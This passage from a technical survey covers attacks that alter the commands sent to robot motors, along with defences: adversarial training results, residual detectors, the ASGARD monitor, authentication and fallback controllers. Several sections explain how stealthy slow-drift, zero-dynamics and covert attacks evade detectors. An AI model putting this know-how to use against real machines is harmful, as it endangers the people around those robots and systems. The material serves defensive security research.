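| Ant, PPO | 2,964 | 3,135 | −114 | 58 | 523 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,324 | 4,705 | 1,319 | 899 | 1,936 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,180 | 3,413 | 1,473 | 1,773 | 2,575 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,548 | 6,228 | 719 | 2,130 | 2,853 |
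| Walker2d, TD3 | 3,953 | 4,725 | 740 | 1,064 | 1,172 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,155 | 3,618 | 621 | 778 | 914 |
| Half-Cheetah, TD3 | 9,745 | 12,088 | 2,941 | 2,902 | 3,228 |

The second critic gave the best result in every row, but most of the robots still lost more than half of their reward to the strongest attack. Only the PPO-trained Hopper did fairly well, keeping 75 percent. Half-Cheetah kept 27 percent with the second critic and 30 percent without it, so its higher score under attack came from performing better in general. For Walker2d, Hopper and Half-Cheetah with TD3, the second critic's advantage over plain noise training was no larger than the reported errors.

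The gains were much clearer against the weaker attack, which lowers the ordinary Q-function. TD3-trained Walker2d earned 4,006 instead of 1,938, and Hopper earned 2,554 instead of 1,110. The method seems to protect a robot well against an attacker who plans poorly.

The team also retested the two games of Tessler and colleagues and reported the better of the two scores for each case. Even without an attack, Ant earned only 705 and Half-Cheetah 1,461, a small fraction of what standard TD3 earned. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tessler and colleagues, who found improvements on most robots. The retest used the settings recommended in the 2019 paper, while the team adjusted its own method's budget and weight for each robot, which probably widened the gap between the methods.

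Searching for δ* slows training. On Walker2d, the TD3 version took 5.4 hours to train instead of 1.9 for the same number of steps. It needed 2.7 hours to match the performance of standard TD3 without an attack.

### What the theory guarantees

For the takeover game, Tessler and colleagues prove that a simple procedure finds the max-min value. In each round, the policy computes its best response to the current adversary, and the adversary moves a fraction η of the way towards its best reply. Each round multiplies the error by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.99 and η = 1, removing 99 percent of the error takes at most about 460 rounds. With η = 0.1, the limit is about 4,600 rounds.

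The proof assumes a finite number of states and exact calculations, and each round involves solving a complete decision problem. It doesn't cover neural networks or the blending game. In the blending game, the adversary's reply would require solving a small max-min problem in every state, so Tessler and colleagues call their algorithm a heuristic there. In the takeover game, the order in which the two players optimize shouldn't matter in theory, but giving the adversary more updates than the policy made the results worse.

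The 2025 paper proves that its second critic converges to the value of a fixed policy under the best attack, and that alternating between updating the critic and improving the policy leads to the optimal policy. One line of the published proof swaps the minimum and the maximum, which are not interchangeable, as Tessler and colleagues' squared-reward example shows, but the argument works if their order is kept. More importantly, the theorem applies only to a policy that follows Q_adv alone, with the weight ω set to 0. No experiment used a weight below 0.4 as its main setting, so the policies in the table have no formal guarantee.

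These theorems give the number of rounds of calculation but not the number of trials a robot needs, which a theory of efficient learning has to include. Learning the takeover game should take fewer trials than learning a general game, because both players' commands affect the robot through the same transition rule. If each player has ten commands, a learner in a general game has to estimate the results of 100 pairs of commands in every state. In the takeover game, it has to estimate the results of only ten commands, and every trial of a command is informative about both players. This reduction is useful when the states and commands form short lists, but it isn't enough to make a bound on the number of trials achievable for a humanoid with dozens of continuous measurements and joint targets.

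### Practising against well-timed attacks

Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy attacked at every step of training can detect the interference and become overcautious. They therefore trained their walking and dancing policies against an attacker that had learned to strike the G1 humanoid at selected moments.

The walking policy starts with ordinary training. Its weights then stay fixed while the attacker learns to make it fall, and afterwards the attacker stays fixed while the policy learns to resist. These two stages alternate for many rounds. The attacker has its own reward and tries to maximize its expected return minus the policy's, so the game isn't zero-sum.

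In simulation, the selective attacker defeated policies trained with random variation every time. Policies trained against the attacker succeeded 95.7 percent of the time under attack and 97.4 percent of the time under random perturbations. Zhang and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the finished policies. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner beat its old adversary but lost to new ones, so these policies may also succeed less often against a new attacker.

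The comparison with constant attacks supports their argument. As the permitted perturbations grew, policies trained under constant attack lost more performance in undisturbed conditions than policies trained with random variation. Training with selective attacks did less harm than training with constant ones. The policy improved as the penalty λ for each strike rose from 0.001 to 0.1, then worsened as λ rose to 10 because the attacker struck too rarely for the policy to learn much.

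In the trials on a real G1 described earlier, these policies did better on every kind of ground than those trained with random variation:

| Ground | Random variation | Selective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Over 100 attempts, successes rose from 64 to 90. In a 48-second dance, the policy trained with random variation lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the policy trained against an attacker finished. This is good evidence that practising against an attacker helps a humanoid deal with the real world, though some of the gain could come from additional training. Nobody altered the real robot's commands in these tests. The attacker in training had also disturbed more than the commands, so we can't tell from the hardware results how much of the improvement came from practising with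 altered commands.

### Attacks that don't fit the training budget

All of these methods assume that the designer can predict how large an attack will be. The 2025 paper tested this assumption on one robot, a Walker2d trained using TD3 with perturbations of up to 0.2. It scored 4,725 without an attack.

| Size of attack | Random | Ordinary Q | Strongest attack | Strongest attack, standard training |
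|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,755 | 4,709 | 4,099 | 2,492 |
| 0.2 | 4,713 | 4,006 | 1,172 | 740 |
| 0.3 | 4,547 | 2,318 | 827 | 359 |
| 0.4 | 4,463 | 941 | 351 | 95 |

The strongest attack reduced the robot's reward by 75 percent with perturbations of the size used in training, whereas random perturbations twice that size reduced it by only 6 percent. Training with perturbations of a given size therefore doesn't ensure that the robot can tolerate every attack of that size. Training helped most at half that size, where the robot kept 87 percent of its reward. A designer might do well to train for larger perturbations than expected, although a single simulated robot is weak evidence for a general rule.

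Real attacks can also differ from those used in training. Reversing a command of 0.8 changes it by 1.6, eight times the budget in these experiments. Interference on one servo's wire may change a single joint's command by any amount, while training under an l∞ limit exposes the policy to small changes in every joint's command.

The takeover game allows changes of any size but makes long attacks extremely rare. With α = 0.1 and 50 commands a second, the adversary has a one in ten billion chance of controlling all ten commands in a given fifth of a second. A policy could train for years without encountering an attack that long, but an intruder overwriting commands in the robot's memory could sustain one.

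### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

Robots are rarely under attack, so even a small loss of normal performance could outweigh the protection. The evidence on whether training causes such a loss is mixed. The second critic raised the undisturbed reward in all seven comparisons, and most of Tessler and colleagues' robots also improved. Tan and colleagues' landers lost no performance under l1 training but lost 21 percent under l2 training. The victims that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned under targeted attack reached 18 percent fewer goals.

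If robust training improves an undisturbed robot's performance, standard training had stopped short of the best policy for that robot, so the improvement isn't a direct benefit of robustness. Tessler and colleagues think that action robustness works as a kind of regularization, which discourages solutions that depend on exact conditions. Their adversary also made the robot try unfamiliar movements, and the takeover version beat the baseline even without the random exploration that training normally needs. Noisy commands alone can also help, and they raised Half-Cheetah's undisturbed reward from 9,745 to 11,167, more than half of the gain from the second critic.

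These bonuses may therefore shrink as ordinary training improves. The losses are harder to remove, because a robot that takes the detour to be safe from attacks will be slower than one that takes the ledge, however well both are trained.

### When no policy can hold out

In the blending game, the adversary can cancel every command once α exceeds one half, and no training can overcome that. If the robot is unstable, even a smaller α can be too large for any trained policy to withstand.

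The balancing robot from the discussion of targeted attacks has a tilt that follows x′ = 1.2x + a + δ and a command that can't exceed 0.6 in either direction. The original victim policy, which commands −0.7x, survives a constant perturbation of up to about 0.43 but falls at 0.45. A policy that commands −1.2x cancels the whole tilt at each step, so only the newest perturbation remains. Under a constant perturbation of 0.45, its tilt never exceeds 0.45 and the robot stays up indefinitely. Training under attack could produce this stronger response.

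But even perfect training can raise the perturbation this robot tolerates only from 0.43 to 0.5. If the attacker can add 0.55, the first push tilts the robot by 0.55, and without correction the tilt would then grow to 0.66. The strongest possible correction brings it down to 0.06, and the attacker's next push raises it to 0.61. The tilt keeps growing with each further step. No policy can prevent this fall, although the attacker is still weaker than the motor.

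Practising against such an attacker is also useless, because every attempt ends in a fall and the policy can't learn which commands were better. This may be what happened with Tessler and colleagues' pole. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts attacks during training so that the task remains solvable. For the balancing robot, this could mean allowing only perturbations from which it could still recover if the attack then stopped. The attacker could add almost 1.2 at a tilt of 2, but less than 0.12 at a tilt of 2.9. A fixed limit small enough to be safe near the tipping point would be far too weak when the robot is upright.

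An intruder has no reason to follow such a restriction. If the real perturbation exceeds what the motors can correct, a different policy won't protect the robot, so a defence has to remove the perturbation before the command reaches the motor.

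## Detecting and correcting altered commands while the robot runs

Checking the policy's inputs or outputs doesn't reveal an action-space attack, so the evidence has to come from the robot's motion. If the policy commands a step to the left and the robot stays where it is, something has gone wrong between the policy and the ground. While the robot runs, software can use a model of the robot to predict its motion from the commands, compare the prediction with the measurements, and raise an alarm if the difference, called the residual, is too large.

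### Computing a residual

If the robot's motion is roughly linear and its sensors measure the whole state x, the residual is

r_{t+1} = x_{t+1} − (A x_t + B a_t)

where A describes how the robot moves by itself and B how a command moves it. Under attack the robot executes a_t + δ_t, so the residual is Bδ_t plus noise. The detector has to use the command as the policy issued it. If it reads the command from a place the attacker has already overwritten, the prediction matches the motion and the residual stays near zero.

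Sensors often don't measure the whole state, so Teixeira and colleagues use a detector that keeps its own estimate. At each step, the detector uses the model to predict the next state, then corrects that prediction with the new sensor readings. The residual is the weighted difference between the actual readings and the readings expected from the corrected estimate. The alarm threshold allows for the residual that noise and model errors cause even without an attack, plus a margin that the designer sets to keep false alarms below a chosen rate.

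The example of the robot on a line, from the discussion of targeted attacks, shows how a threshold works. A constant δ of 0.2 holds the robot at 0.4, but the attack is still visible because the victim commands −0.2 at every step and the robot doesn't move. The residual between commanded and actual motion is 0.2.

Suppose bumps and slips add random motion with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the robot takes 50 steps a second. The table gives the average time between false alarms and the chance of an alarm at each attacked step.

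| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Alarm per step, δ = 0.1 | Alarm per step, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7 seconds | 16% | 84% |
| 0.20 | 5 minutes | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 10 hours | 0.13% | 16% |

With the highest threshold, an attack with δ = 0.2 would go unnoticed for about six steps on average, and one with δ = 0.1 for about 15 seconds. Averaging the residual over 25 steps reduces the noise to 0.01, so a threshold of 0.05 would almost certainly detect the weaker attack within half a second. But the average can miss a large change that lasts one step, since a δ of 0.5 would raise it by only 0.02. A designer would therefore need to check both the residual at each step and the average.

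### Slow drift

The example assumes that the model is right. When a real robot picks up a load or wears out a bearing, the residual gains a constant part that no attacker caused. A designer can let the detector learn this offset by moving its baseline 1 percent of the way towards the current residual at each step. An attacker can exploit this by increasing δ by slightly less than 0.0005 per step, which keeps the residual within 0.05 of the baseline. After about half a minute, δ reaches 0.7, which is more than the victim can counteract if its command is capped at 0.6.

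Teixeira and colleagues tested a slow attack on a laboratory process in which two pumps fill four water tanks. They gradually added a bias to one pump command and one sensor reading. A tank overflowed about 155 seconds later, and the residual never reached the alarm threshold. The attacker needed to know how much a constant bias would eventually change the water levels and the residual, but did not need to know the current state of the tanks.

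An attacker can also learn to avoid most alarms, as the one trained by Wang and colleagues did. But even their lowest detection rate, 7 percent of attacked steps, could soon expose an attacker. If each attacked step had an independent 7 percent chance of setting off the alarm, the chance of getting through 50 of them without an alarm would be under 3 percent. An operator might ignore those alarms if the detector also goes off often when there is no attack, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often it does.

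### Attacks that leave almost no residual

This kind of detector cannot catch some attacks, however low its threshold. In a zero-dynamics attack, the attacker alters only the commands, choosing changes whose effects cancel out in everything the sensors measure.

Suppose a machine has a measured position p and an internal motion q that no sensor measures:

p′ = p + q + a and q′ = 0.2q − a

Without an attack, q decays quickly. An attacker starts with a push of 0.01, which makes p 0.01 and q −0.01. From then on the attacker adds δ = −q at every step, which keeps p constant but multiplies q by 1.2 each time. After 30 more steps, q has grown to about 2.4 in magnitude. The residual is 0.01 at the first push and zero afterwards. The attacker doesn't have to read any signal, because they can compute the whole series of perturbations in advance from the model.

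Teixeira and colleagues show that such an attack works if the attacker can alter the necessary commands and knows exactly how the machine responds to them and what its sensors measure. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the controller or the detector. Because the sensor readings don't change, the controller acts as it would without the attack, and a learned policy would be no better protected than a conventional controller. The attack is dangerous only if the hidden motion grows, as q does here, rather than fading away.

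In their test on the water tanks, the attack began at about 30 seconds and had emptied a tank by about 55 seconds. Only shortly after that did the residual rise sharply past the threshold, because a pump reached its limit and the attacker's perturbations no longer cancelled out. Teixeira and colleagues conclude that oversized actuators make these attacks worse, because the attacker can continue longer before reaching a limit. In the example above, an actuator that couldn't add more than 0.6 would stop the cancellation after about two dozen steps, with q at about 0.66.

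The need for an exact model makes the attack hard to carry out on a robot, though *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) cites an extension to nonlinear systems that the attacker knows only imprecisely. Extra sensors may protect the robot better. If a machine measures more independent quantities than it has commands, the attacker usually can't alter the commands without affecting the measurements. The Booster T1 is probably a poor target because it measures far more quantities than its twelve joint commands.

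A covert attack evades detection by extra sensors by falsifying their readings too. *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) describes an attacker who adds δ to the command, uses a model to calculate how δ will change the measurements, and subtracts that change before the measurements reach the controller. The controller then receives exactly what it would have received without the attack. It can't detect the attack by sending test signals either, because the machine responds to them normally and the attacker hides only the effect of δ.

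Smith simulated an attack on two irrigation canals. The attacker lowered the water level in the first canal by 0.1 metres while the reported level stayed at 0.64 metres. When the operator later raised the target to 0.94 metres, the real level settled at 0.84 metres. The largest visible sign was a ten-minute deviation of 0.03 metres in the second canal's reported level. Smith thought noise and ordinary changes in flow would hide this deviation, although the flow disturbance in the same simulation moved the water level by only about 0.02 metres.

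The proof requires the machine to be linear, but not its controller, so replacing the controller with a neural network doesn't help the defender. A walking robot is much harder to model than a canal because its feet strike the ground, but Ueda and Kwon's mirrored TurtleBot shows that a covert attack can work on a simple real robot.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What the attacker must know | What can expose it |
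|---|---|---|---|
| Slow bias | Commands, and possibly sensor readings | Roughly how a constant bias changes the state and the residual | A more accurate model with a fixed baseline |
| Zero-dynamics | Commands only | An exact model of the machine and its sensors | Another sensor, or an actuator reaching its limit |
| Covert | Commands and sensor readings | An accurate model of the machine | A sensor the attacker can't alter, or secretly encoded readings |

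*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) notes that a covert attacker with a perfect model can do unlimited damage, and describes multiplicative watermarking, a way to encode sensor readings. A filter changes each reading before it crosses the network, and a second filter at the other end reverses the change. Suppose the first filter multiplies readings by 1.3. If an attacker who doesn't know this subtracts 0.1 to hide a movement of 0.1, the second filter divides that subtraction by 1.3, reducing it to 0.077, so 0.023 of the movement remains for the detector to find.

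An attacker could also be detected while learning the model needed for the attack. *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026) examines whether an attacker can avoid detection while learning a model over an industrial network with strict timing, and how this depends on the model's complexity.

### Detectors tested with learned policies

Most of this theory concerns machines with conventional controllers. A residual detector doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its commands, but a robot that needs a learned policy is usually also hard to model, so researchers have trained neural networks and other statistical models to make the detector's predictions.

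*Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy* (Patel, Saridena and colleagues, 2018) describes two monitors built for a ground vehicle with a learned controller. The first checks whether a command suits the current camera image. The second predicts the coming images from the commands and compares them with what the camera records. Only the second looks for the mismatch that an action-space attack causes. The first could also help, but only if it reads the command after the attacker has altered it.

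Later work tests such detectors systematically. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) changes a simulated robot's physics or observations at a random moment and measures how quickly several prediction models detect the change and how often they raise false alarms. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes a test, similar to a selective attack, that exaggerates the robot's movement only when the policy issues one particular command. A detector that uses only the robot's states picks up scattered anomalies, while one that also uses the commands gets a consistent signal each time that command appears.

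Detectors that need little computation can do well on tests like these. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses just two statistics, the average over an episode and a measure of similarity to the training data. Its reported accuracy is about 5 percentage points higher than that of strong alternatives, with roughly a six-hundredth of the computation. But an average over an episode may come too late for a robot that falls within half a second.

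*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers faults in which the motor executes something other than the recorded command. According to the paper, the errors of learned models tend to grow towards the end of a run and when the robot touches something, so a detector can raise an alarm after a fault begins even if the fault had no effect. This could cause many false alarms in a walking robot, which touches the ground at every step.

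The anomalies in these tests are faults and changes in physics. A detector that can detect them would probably also detect a crude attack, but the tests don't include an attacker who shapes δ to avoid the alarm. Wang and colleagues tested a vehicle against such an attacker, but the vehicle's controller was hand-designed.

### Compensating for an attack

An alarm alone doesn't help a drone, because it can't stop in midair. The residual also estimates δ, so software can subtract the estimate from the next command. For the robot on a line, subtracting 0.2 brings it back to its goal. But the estimate is one step old. If the attacker alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, the correction has the wrong sign every time and doubles the error to 0.4. The corrected command must also stay within the allowed range, so the correction fails if the victim is already at its limit.

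*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) adds a learned correction of this kind to a policy with fixed weights. The correction stays near zero until a fault appears and fades once the fault is gone. In two simulated environments, it improved performance for every type and severity of fault tested. In *Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks* (2025), a reinforcement learning agent adds a correction only when the vehicle's measured motion departs from the model's estimate.

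Both approaches work only after the robot has moved wrongly. Software placed after the point of tampering could instead correct the command before the motor receives it.

### How ASGARD repairs commands

Salehi and Pattabiraman built ASGARD to detect and correct altered commands on a quadcopter. It extends ARMOR, a controller that Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) designed to withstand false sensor readings such as forged GPS signals. Both systems train in two stages, using a teacher that has information no real drone would have and a student that learns to work without it.

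ASGARD's teacher encoder is a neural network that receives the drone's position, orientation and velocities, and a description of the attack, including its size, duration and which command it affects. It compresses these inputs into 15 numbers, called a latent. The policy learns with PPO to compute its four commands (pitch, roll, thrust and gain) from the latent alone. Another small network uses the latent to predict the state the drone should reach next without interference.

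The new component is the monitor, a small network between the policy and the motors. In the notation used so far, it computes

â_t = M(l_t, ã_t, ŝ_{t+1})

where l_t is the latent, ã_t the command as it arrives, ŝ_{t+1} the expected next state, and â_t the command that goes to the motors. During training, the monitor receives a mixture of intact and altered commands and learns to output what the policy originally issued. It has no alarm and no threshold. It processes every command, and ideally passes the intact ones through unchanged.

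A real drone has no description of the attack, so the student encoder uses the drone's states over the last 80 time steps, along with its previous commands. The encoder is a recurrent network because an attack shows up as a pattern over time. It learns to produce the same latent as the teacher and to lead the policy to the same commands. A student monitor learns to make the same corrections as the teacher's monitor. After training, the drone runs the student encoder, the policy and the student monitor.

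ARMOR has a similar encoder but no monitor. Its policy can change its commands in response to an attack, but the motors execute whatever reaches them.

### Results in simulation

Salehi and Pattabiraman tested the drone on flights to randomly chosen points. They added biases to one command at a time for up to 90 to 150 seconds, or to all four for up to 60 seconds. The single-command biases ranged up to ±4 for pitch, ±1 for roll, ±5 for thrust and ±15 for gain. In the combined attack, they ranged up to 1 for each command. The table gives the share of missions completed, then the share that ended in a crash. The rest ran out of time.

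| Altered command | Plain reinforcement learning | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18% / 69% | 25% / 57% | 95% / 0% |
| Roll | 19% / 80% | 23% / 75% | 94% / 0% |
| Thrust | 61% / 3% | 68% / 0% | 97% / 0% |
| Gain | 64% / 35% | 85% / 14% | 94% / 0% |
| Average of the four | 40% / 47% | 50% / 36% | 95% / 0% |
| All four at once | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 67% / 10% |

ASGARD's advantage over ARMOR is largest for pitch and roll, where an altered command tilts the drone directly. It is much smaller for gain, where ARMOR already completed 85 percent of missions.

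Salehi and Pattabiraman tested ASGARD and ARMOR on unfamiliar attacks by training both on attacks against a single command and then altering a different one.

| Trained on | Tested on | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Roll | 18% / 81% | 80% / 12% |
| Pitch | Thrust | 50% / 10% | 60% / 6% |
| Pitch | Gain | 80% / 15% | 91% / 5% |
| Gain | Pitch | 16% / 82% | 44% / 10% |
| Gain | Roll | 14% / 86% | 81% / 18% |
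| Gain | Thrust | 64% / 4% | 96% / 0% |

ASGARD did better than ARMOR in all six cases, but it protected clearly less well than it did against familiar attacks. When trained on gain alone, it completed fewer than half of the missions in which pitch was altered. Salehi and Pattabiraman describe its success rate as roughly two to three times ARMOR's, but by their own averages it was 1.6 times as high after training on pitch and 2.4 times as high after training on gain.

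They also tested biases that grew gradually, either continuously or in small jumps, but only on roll. ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR crashed in every one. They call these attacks stealthy, but they didn't check whether a detector would have missed them, and a bias that crashes an unprotected drone every time soon becomes obvious. The result does show that ASGARD can follow a growing bias, which a detector with a moving baseline would miss.

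Some of the evidence is hard to interpret. The published results don't include the number of missions behind each percentage, or how many missions ASGARD completes without an attack. Without that second number, we can't tell whether the attacks caused ASGARD to fail 5 percent of its missions. The average distance from the destination during an attack was at most 0.61 metres in every test, yet a mission counted as successful if the drone came within 5 metres. Given those figures, far fewer of the unprotected drones should have run out of time.

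### What ASGARD takes for granted

The monitor can repair only tampering that happens before a command reaches it. Its output changes at every step, so it must be stored in writable memory, as the policy's commands are. An attacker who overwrites that output or interferes with the motor wiring bypasses the defence entirely. Salehi and Pattabiraman say that the monitor shortens the time during which tampering works, but they don't measure by how much.

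The latent and the expected next state are also recomputed at every step, and the monitor depends on both. The policy computes its command from the latent alone, so if an attacker can't alter the latent, the drone could repair the command more simply by running a second copy of the policy where the monitor runs and using that copy's output. If the policy doesn't choose at random, this would recover the command exactly, whatever the attacker did to the first copy's output. Salehi and Pattabiraman don't test this alternative. A learned monitor would need to improve on it in some way, for example by working even when the latent is damaged.

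ASGARD's lead might have been smaller against different baselines. Dash and colleagues explicitly excluded attacks on actuators and onboard software when they designed ARMOR. Salehi and Pattabiraman retrained it under action-space attacks, with the same privileged information as ASGARD, but it still could not change a command after the attacker had altered it. They left out policies trained by the methods of Tessler and colleagues or with a second critic, which are meant for altered commands, because ARMOR had outperformed adversarial training. However, that comparison concerned false sensor readings.

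The tests used biases from fixed ranges and included no attacker who adapted to the defence. The monitor is a neural network, and the attacker controls one of its inputs, the arriving command. An attacker with a copy of the monitor could search for inputs that make it output harmful commands, much as other attackers search for harmful perturbations.

Finally, the tests used only one simulated quadcopter, and Salehi and Pattabiraman leave real drones and other robots to future work. On real hardware, wind, worn propellers and delays would also affect the data from the last 80 time steps, and the monitor might correct commands that nobody had altered.

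### Authenticated commands and protected memory

Conventional security measures can protect the same commands without a learned model of the robot. With authentication, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from each command and a running counter. The motor driver recalculates the tag with the same key and rejects the command if the tags differ. The counter also lets the driver reject old commands that an attacker has recorded and resent. Each guess at a 32-bit tag has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right.

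The tag protects a command from when the software adds the tag until the driver checks it, including over any network, radio link or data bus in between. It doesn't help if an attacker overwrites the command beforehand, because the software then adds a valid tag to a false command. It also doesn't protect the wiring after the driver. The counter and a time limit let the driver notice dropped or delayed messages. Older hardware may lack room for a tag, since a message on a classical CAN bus holds only 8 bytes of data.

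Smith recommends secure links and physical protection for sensors and actuators because monitoring the signals can't reveal a covert attacker. Authenticating the sensor readings would help even if the commands stayed unprotected. An attacker who can't falsify the readings can't hide the effect of δ, so a residual detector might catch the attack.

To protect the command inside the computer, the processor can allow only the control program to write to the memory that holds it. A data-only attack may still succeed if it exploits an error in the control program itself, because that program has permission to write there. Running the policy and adding the tag on a separate small processor would leave less software with errors to exploit.

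### Hardware limits

A limit in the motor electronics, such as a maximum current or speed, applies to every command, no matter where upstream an attacker changed it. Such a limit suits a machine that is safe when it moves slowly, such as a factory arm or a delivery robot. Salehi and Pattabiraman point out that hardware interlocks are meant for catastrophic failures and don't catch small, gradual changes.

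Even a strict limit on commands may not keep a balancing robot from falling. The tilting robot discussed earlier follows x′ = 1.2x + ã. Suppose its hardware keeps the executed command ã between −0.6 and 0.6. Starting from a tilt of 0, an attacker who replaces the command with 0.6 at every step tilts the robot to 0.6, 1.32, 2.18 and 3.22. The robot can't recover beyond 3, so four permitted commands are enough to make it fall. Halving the limit doesn't help, because it also halves the tilt from which the robot can recover, and the attacker still needs only four steps.

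### A fallback controller

The remaining option is to stop using the attacked commands. A simple backup controller takes over from the learned policy when the robot gets close to a state it can't recover from. Engineers can prove that such a controller keeps the robot safe if it takes over in any state within a certain range, which is rarely possible for a large neural network.

For the tilting robot, a controller that pushes back with up to 0.6 can recover from any tilt below 3. One step with a hostile command of 0.6 takes the robot from a tilt of 2 to exactly 3, so the robot has to switch to this controller before its tilt reaches 2. The switch depends only on the tilt, so it doesn't require detecting the attack or knowing its cause. This method also works against a zero-dynamics attack if a sensor measures the dangerous quantity, but not against false sensor readings.

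The backup needs its own connection to the motors. If it shares the attacked link and the attacker adds 0.45 to every command, its strongest correction shrinks to 0.15, and it can recover only from tilts below 0.75.

Several existing systems have part of this design. SoS-VO's *Networked Control Systems 2015* summarizes a prototype, tried on a simple automation system, that gives a machine a local fallback controller when it normally takes its commands over a network. In *PID-Piper*, Dash, Li and colleagues (2021) run a second controller beside a robotic vehicle's main one, but the second controller is learned and meant for sensor attacks. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) describes a learned detector for unsafe states and extra learned policies that take over in them. It reports much better robustness with no noticeable loss of performance, but a learned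 backup comes without a proof.

| Defence | Part of the control link it covers | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected memory | Inside the computer, until the command leaves it | Errors in the control program, and anything after the computer |
| Authenticated commands | From adding the tag to checking it | Commands altered before the tag, and the motor wiring |
| ASGARD's monitor | From the policy to the monitor | Anything after the monitor |
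| Residual detector | The whole link, through the resulting motion | Small or slow changes, zero-dynamics and covert attacks |
| Hardware limits | Everything before the limit | Harmful commands within the limit |
| Fallback controller | The whole link, if it has its own route to the motors | False sensor readings, and tampering with that route |

Authentication and protected memory can stop an altered command before the robot moves. Together they cover most of the link, and the main gap is the motor wiring. Zhang's proposed check of the signal on the wire would detect tampering there directly, without a model of the robot.
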